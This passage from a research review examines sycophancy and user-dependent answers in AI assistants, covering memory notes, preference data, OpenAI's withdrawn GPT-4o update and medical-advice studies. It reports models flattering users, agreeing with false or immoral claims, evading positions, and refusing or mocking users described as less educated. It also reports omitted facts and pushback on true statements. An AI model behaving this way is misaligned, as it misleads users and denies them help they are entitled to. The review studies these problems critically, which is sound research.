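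The effect of emotion is clearer evidence, because the researchers added only a description of the user's mood. Averaged across the models, the share of replies that withheld criticism rose by 12.9 percentage points when the user was described as lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. Joyful users don't need gentler treatment, so any mention of feelings may shift a reply's focus from the user's behaviour to their feelings.

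When responding to 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, models hardly ever switched from disagreeing to agreeing. They were more likely to stop taking a position, which Li and colleagues call *evasive sycophancy*. When the user was angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63 percentage points. That is only about 24 posts, because GPT-4o initially disagreed with about 38.

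A lonely person who tells a story may not want a judgment that evening, and a friend might reasonably wait for a better moment. But the defendant in the juror's story is serving 18 years, and the juror's mood has no bearing on whether the trial was fair.

### What a memory system keeps

A memory system saves short notes from earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. A note about kidney disease can improve an answer, but a note can also preserve a user's mistake. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with 598 questions on science, medicine and morals. For each question, language models wrote an earlier chat in which a user expressed a misconception or, for the moral questions, a principle that would excuse the wrong act. The model being tested then answered with no history, the whole chat, or notes from one of three commercial memory systems.

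The researchers took the questions a model got right with no history and counted how often it switched to the answer the user's mistake implied. These are the results for GPT-5.2.

| Context | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| No history (repeated runs) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

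The main reason seems to be what the notes leave out. On the moral questions, Mem0 reduced each chat to an average of 1.3 notes and 47 tokens, and it tended to keep the user's belief but drop the assistant's reply. The rate with Mem0 was therefore almost the same whether the assistant had objected in the earlier chat (42.1 percent) or supported the user (43.7 percent). With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rate was 15.7 percent after an objection and 24.8 percent after support. If the user had accepted the correction, even Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9 percent.

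The prompt used to present the chat also affects how often a switch occurs. In a further test on the moral questions, the whole chat led to a switch 12.6 percent of the time with a minimal prompt and 21.4 percent of the time with the prompt normally used for memories.

Memory caused large increases only on moral questions, and added just about two percentage points on science and medicine. A model could interpret a note about someone's principles as a request to apply them in its answer, and a person's values are relevant to some advice. But the researchers chose moral questions on which people strongly agree, so the switches were probably still mistakes.

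Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies with Mem0. Warning the model that memories might contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0 to 26.5 percent. Passing the assistant's side of the chat to the memory system lowered it to 20.3 percent, although the resulting notes often attributed the correction to the user. Replacing the notes with a summary of similar length lowered it the most, to 12.8 percent, and slightly improved recall on a separate test of long conversations. But this method cannot reconcile old summaries with new ones, so it may get worse as summaries accumulate.

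Memory also spreads correct beliefs. When the user in the earlier chat had been right, notes corrected most of GPT-5.2's wrong moral answers, though there were only about ten. Litvak and Liu also found that memory made advice safer and more useful. These results are a reason to keep memory and store corrections alongside beliefs.

A short profile of the user can have a similar effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, counts only *inappropriate agreement*, in which a reply endorses or fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages, each suited to a particular invented user, and sent them to 14 models. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o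 Mini. A different user's profile made little difference. Some of the increase might be legitimate, if the matching profile made a claim about the user's own life more believable.

Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent of messages from users who seemed open to it. The two groups of messages did not contain the same claims, but the difference suggests that a user's manner can affect whether a model agrees.

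### Where the pressure comes from

Training a model to be warm may make it sycophantic. Another common explanation for sycophancy is that the people who compare replies during preference optimisation like to be agreed with. The Meta researchers checked this in three public datasets of comparisons. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

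| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, but not Chatbot Arena, where anyone can vote and the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries slightly preferred disagreement when a moral claim was invalid. The result seems to depend on who the raters are and what the collection asks them to do. The researchers didn't train models on these collections, so they can't say how much sycophancy each would produce.

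An automated judge can add to the pressure to agree if its instructions equate kindness with agreement. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, and had Claude write a scoring guide for each. The guide for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 percent with a neutral guide and 36.9 percent with guides that favoured the opposite values. The effect is small even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

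### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, which made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

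In a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

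The update combined several changes, including one to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not publish an experiment that separated the changes, so how much each contributed is unclear. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Later tests of notes and profiles have begun to provide that evidence.

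Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But it did well on standard evaluations, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. Asking users what they like is a poor way to detect sycophancy, since people enjoy being agreed with. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

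### What agreement does to people

People rate sycophantic replies more highly, and the replies can also change how they see a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the narrator, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In a second, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

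| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot (seven-point scales) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality. In the experiment with imagined disputes, the effects held whether the replies sounded human or machine-like, so the verdict probably mattered more than the manner. But the other group in that experiment read criticism, so the difference between the groups includes the effect of criticism as well as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have been correct to feel more in the right.

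*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot.

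That is a small difference, and they did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than users who talked to the neutral one. This fits the possibility that criticism from the comparison chatbot accounts for part of the earlier effect on quarrels.

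To make the neutral chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model delete any validating language from its replies. This removed courtesy along with agreement, so the study can't show which of the two affected people's satisfaction.

When 500 people tried all three styles, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one as the style they most wanted to continue with, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

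A model can also keep users comfortable while arguing against them. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 616 people on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o, while a control group only recorded their views. When the researchers assigned the model a side, opinions moved towards that side, by 0.96 points on an 11-point scale for "not far enough" and 0.38 for "too far". Yet the model praised the user's insight in at least 94 percent of conversations in every group that talked with it.

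A judge model classified 87 to 98 percent of the conversations in each group as sycophantic. Sycophancy was associated with feeling aligned with the model and enjoying the conversation, but not with changes of opinion. Because so few conversations lacked sycophancy, the estimate of its link to opinion change has a margin of error of about half a point either way. That is enough to hide an effect as large as the 0.37-point shift the model caused when it had no assigned side.

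### Needless disagreement and ordinary courtesy

A developer trying to reduce sycophancy can also overcorrect, so that the assistant strongly challenges valid claims, which the Meta researchers call "inappropriate pushback". Buchan showed how easily this can happen, using a steering vector made from the difference between the model's activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. The vector cut agreement on the two-sided topics by 89 percent, but also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20 percent. With the neutral prompt, the vector at half strength lowered agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent.

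Testing only false statements would not have revealed the damage, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. The experiment used one small model and a simple kind of steering. More selective methods may do better, but they should also be tested on true statements.

Some affirmation is good manners. People often say something kind before they correct a friend, and Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to take advice when it is polite. If so, some of the reassurance and indirectness they measured could make users more likely to heed a warning. An assistant that cut all of it to avoid sycophancy might be no more honest, and users might listen to it less.

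Politeness can also change the message. "You might want to check with a pharmacist at some point" makes the danger sound smaller than "Don't take these together until you've asked a pharmacist", although both recommend the same thing. A comparison of extracted claims could easily miss this difference, so the developer should also show each version to readers and ask them how serious the risk is and what they would do. If their answers match, the assistant can include the sentence of sympathy for the man with the bad back without weakening the warning.

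## Harms from misreading the user

An assistant that never flatters anyone can still serve people badly if it guesses wrongly who they are or misuses a correct guess. The exchanges in this table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Who is asking | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guess is wrong | A hospital pharmacist typing in a hurry | "ibuprofin + ramipril, whats the renal risk" | "Your kidneys clean your blood, and some tablets can upset them. Ask your pharmacist!" |
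| The guess is right but irrelevant | A man whose saved notes include his 30 years as a bus driver | "How long do I boil an egg?" | "Six minutes. After 30 years of timetables, you'll manage that!" |
| The guess is right and relevant, but the adjustment goes too far | The same man, who has no medical training | "Why can't I take ibuprofen with ramipril?" | "They just don't get on. Leave the details to your doctor." |

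The pharmacist and the driver may both feel talked down to, but for different reasons. Better evidence about the pharmacist would have improved the reply to her, but more evidence wouldn't help the driver, because the assistant already understood him correctly and still left out the reason he asked for. In the egg example, the assistant only had to ignore the note.

### Unequal accuracy and refusals

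The best-known evidence that models serve some users worse than others comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. One described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, and another described Alexei, from a "small village in Russia, not much school there".

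On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no user biography. Only Claude refused more often, declining 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent with no biography. The researchers judged 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking.

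A follow-up experiment used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, so that only the education differed. It measured the percentage of SciQ questions the models answered correctly.

| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
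| American, little education | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's 26-point drop for the less educated Iranian is alarming, although some of it may come from refusals, which did not count as correct answers. GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did much worse with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so its losses are probably due more to the extra text than to the user's education. On TruthfulQA, Llama did slightly better with these biographies than without them. Once the biographies are matched, most of the evidence that models penalise poor education comes from Claude's results.

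The study's main weakness is its invented biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge are caricatures that may exaggerate the results. The biographies may also have confused Claude about its role. When a foreign user with little schooling asked about investing, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude seems to have played the villager instead of answering him. The reply is still useless, but the mistake is about who is speaking rather than who is listening. Role confusion does not explain other refusals. Claude told one user that a question seemed outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it could answer the question for other people.

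People also rarely introduce themselves with a biography. *Dialect vs Demographics* tested whether this matters, using two small open models and unfinished sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user's introduction said he was Black, but almost never when the request was in African American English instead, and the replies to dialect were also less sanitised. The dialect prompts were caricatures too ("Yo, I'ma need some help wif this"), but the result is a good reason not to treat a stated identity as a stand-in for how a person would write.

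### Answers that leave things out

Outright refusals of ordinary questions now seem rare. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent of medical questions across nine languages and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent, but it varied the language of the question, not the description of the user. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varied the user's identity in requests for career advice and found that GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused, but their hedging and tone differed between groups.

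A user can easily miss that an answer leaves out information, because it still looks complete. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial language, and in wording that suggested high or low health literacy. The five models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all of them, and medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But wording that suggested low health literacy led the models to omit more information, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Colloquial language alone had no such effect.

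The difference is small compared with the 0.79-point gap between the best and worst models. The high-literacy questions also gave clearer context, so some of the difference may come from their precision. The driver would still be worse off if he didn't get the warning about his kidneys because he used everyday words for his tablets.

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found a similar pattern for less fluent English. They had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. The replies did not reproduce the spelling mistakes in the requests. But a one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with replies that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.21 points for making a model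 ten times larger.

Content, meaning how fully the request developed its ideas, had one of the largest effects, but a less developed request gives the model less information to work with. Spelling and punctuation also had a relatively large effect, which is better evidence that models respond to the quality of the English itself.

AI assistants can give less basic information to people who sound knowledgeable. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models about quitting smoking on behalf of 12 invented users. Five of the models gave self-described experts fewer of seven basic facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.2 facts and experts 2.7. This could be sensible, since a lung specialist probably knows what nicotine withdrawal feels like. The researchers counted facts by searching for key phrases, so they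 could not tell whether the experts' answers included something more useful instead.

Every model was also less likely to name prescription drugs for quitting when the user was 16. GPT-5.5 named them in 22 percent of replies to teenagers and 88 percent of replies to users aged 40 or 68. Part of this difference is justified, because US regulators have not approved these drugs for adolescents. However, official US guidance says that the evidence on treating adolescents is insufficient, not that the drugs are harmful to them. A good answer could tell the teenager that the drugs exist but are not approved for his age. If the assistant doesn't mention them, he has to find out about them elsewhere, but giving him the same answer as an adult could mislead him.

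### When wording changes medical advice

A model can also change its recommendation because of how a patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They gave the original and altered messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a specialised medical model, and compared the advice.

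The researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when they reran the original message. For example, if the advice changes in 10 percent of reruns and in 17 percent of runs with added typos, the typos account for 7 percentage points. The table shows their results for whether the patient should manage the problem at home, in percentage points above the rerun rate.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
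|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "kind of") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Patient's gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The last column covers only cases with a clinician's answer to compare, so its figures can exceed those in the column before it. Advice about clinician visits or tests changed less, by about 3 points on average. Extra spaces led to about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Overall accuracy did not fall, so other changes must have offset the errors towards too little care, but a patient whom the model wrongly tells to stay at home can still be harmed.

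The medical facts may not have stayed the same. Typos and spacing don't change them, but a patient whose head "really" hurts may be describing a worse headache, and one who "maybe" has chest pain is giving weaker evidence. Comparing models with doctors helps to settle the question, because doctors should respond to any real difference.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared ten physicians with five models on original and altered versions of cases. On the original cases, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians (91.7 percent against 90.5), but it lost 10 points when the language became more expressive. The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. On those cases, the average loss across changes of tone and gender was 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B,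 while the physicians gained 0.8. This selection makes the physicians look steadier than they are, but it does not explain the models' losses. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had also found that models were more sensitive to gender and style than 36 medical students were.

The direction of the errors is less certain. In *The Medium is the Message*, altered messages pushed models towards too little care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended too much care to begin with, and the alterations often made this worse. The first experiment extracted the advice from free-form replies to patients, while the second asked for separate yes-or-no decisions, which may account for the difference. All of these models are well behind current ones, so a developer would have to repeat the test to know whether a new assistant makes such errors, and in which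 direction.

### Remembered facts in the wrong place

Memory can make advice safer and more useful, but it also gives an assistant more chances to bring up something irrelevant. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 questions to measure this, based on long conversation histories for 20 users. The questions test for three problems:

- **Irrelevance.** Some questions have nothing to do with what the assistant remembers, as when a keen cook asks about web protocols. Others only seem related, as when a basketball player asks how a friend should recover from a muscle pulled while jogging.
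- **Sycophancy.** The assistant might accept a false claim linked to the user's interests, take the user's side on a moral question, or "remember" something the user never told it.
- **Repetition.** The assistant might keep using the same memories in answers to different questions.

The researchers tested six models, first without memory and then with four ways of adding it. RAG looks up passages from earlier chats, while Mem0, MemU and MemOS are more elaborate memory systems. These are the results for GPT-4o mini. Higher scores are better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well the system recalled past conversations.

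| Memory | Unrelated questions | Seemingly related questions | Overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.6 | 83.1 | – |
| RAG | 77.6 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 36.6 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

Memory lowered all six models' overall scores, by between 26 and 61 percent. However, human reviewers had kept a question only if the reply with memory seemed worse than the reply without it. The scores therefore measure how models behave on questions chosen because memory causes trouble, not how often an ordinary user would run into such trouble.

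Hu and colleagues trace the problem to both retrieval and generation. The memory systems returned notes even when none fitted the question, and the models gave those notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjustment for length. Better matching would not be enough to fix the problem, because the basketball player's notes are about sport.

The researchers also tried filtering or condensing the notes before the model answered. The most effective methods improved the overall score by up to 20 percent but often made recall worse, by up to 8.5 percent. Gentler methods preserved recall but improved the score by at most 6.7 percent. Intrusive replies are not simply a side effect of good memory, though, since Mem0 recalled almost nothing correctly in this test and still produced them.

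### Patronising speech

The most familiar form of over-accommodation is *elderspeak*, a way of talking to older people that resembles baby talk, with a sing-song voice, very short sentences and pet names such as "dear". In the early 1980s, the psychologist Linnda Caporael recorded nursing home staff talking to residents. When she filtered out the words, listeners could not tell baby talk addressed to residents from baby talk addressed to children.

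Ellen Ryan, Howard Giles and colleagues described how simplified speech to older people can reinforce itself. A speaker notices someone's age, assumes they will struggle to understand, and speaks more simply. The older person then has fewer chances to show what they know and may lose confidence, which seems to confirm the speaker's assumption.

Some adjustments do help older adults. In experiments by Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden, they followed instructions better when the speaker explained more and used fewer nested clauses. Slow speech, a high voice and very short sentences did not help. *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) describes evidence that older adults may find it harder to work out an unfamiliar word from its context. So an assistant would probably help an 80-year-old more by defining "NSAID" than by shortening the answer, and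 many 30-year-olds would appreciate the definition too.

Very little evidence shows whether models talk down to older people. *ElderBench* (2026) tests whether software agents understand older people's phrasing of requests, not how the agents address them. The smoking study gives some indirect reassurance about content, since GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs as often to a 68-year-old as to a 40-year-old, but it did not measure condescension. For non-native speakers, the clearest examples are still Claude 3 Opus's replies to caricatured users. It correctly told Alexei that the answer was a bar graph, but in broken English and with an added "da?" Neither experiment included a user described as disabled.

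Researchers could easily test this directly by sending a model the same questions from users aged 35 and 80, then counting pet names, praise for ordinary tasks, missing facts and suggestions to ask a relative. They should also ask people of about 80 whether they find the replies patronising.

### What the remedies fix

| Remedy | Helps most when | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring identity cues | The guess is irrelevant | Can discard facts that should change the answer |
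| Showing users the inferred profile | The guess is wrong | Users have to check it, and a model can misuse a correct profile |
| Asking | A wrong guess would change the answer | Takes up the user's time |
| Setting a minimum of facts for every answer | The adjustment goes too far | Experts have to write the list and its exceptions |
| Auditing paired prompts | The developer does not know which problems exist | Finds problems without fixing them |

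An assistant that ignored all identity cues in order to be fair would miss facts that matter, such as age and pregnancy in advice about drugs. Removing the cues may also have side effects. In another part of *The Medium is the Message*, models diagnosed patients in simulated conversations. Removing the patient's gender reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women, but overall accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points. The missing information probably didn't cause the drop, since the researchers had excluded cases where gender was relevant, and changing everything to capital letters lowered accuracy by about as much. Removing cues from spelling or tone would be even harder, because a person or program would have to rewrite the message without losing a symptom.

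Showing the profile would have helped the pharmacist, who could have quickly corrected "no medical training". The driver would have agreed with that line and still not learned why the drugs are a bad combination. Asking users about themselves has the same limit, because it can establish who they are but not how much the answer should change as a result.

For the driver, the most useful remedy is a minimum set of facts. Yousefi and colleagues wrote a system prompt with a "factual floor", core facts that every user should receive when relevant, while tone and vocabulary could still vary. The prompt narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in all six models, by 25 to 62 points for naming prescription drugs. But it also forbade the models to leave out drug names because of a user's apparent age, so part of the improvement came from telling 16-year-olds about drugs that are not approved for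 them. The researchers conclude that the floor has to take age into account.

The same prompt also increased the total number of facts in some models and reduced it in others. Xu and colleagues got similarly mixed results with a prompt that told models to keep the medical content constant. Omissions fell by about 8 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 percent in Qwen3.6-Plus, but rose slightly in DeepSeek V4 Pro. Developers therefore cannot assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another.

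Developers therefore need to audit their assistants whichever remedy they choose. They can adapt the test for sycophancy, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue about the user, such as age. Someone who knows the subject then has to decide which differences between the replies are justified, because a simple check for equality would flag a correct answer to a 16-year-old smoker. That check would also pass an assistant that left out the kidney risk for everybody, so the reviewer should compare each reply with a correct answer as well as with the other reply in the pair.
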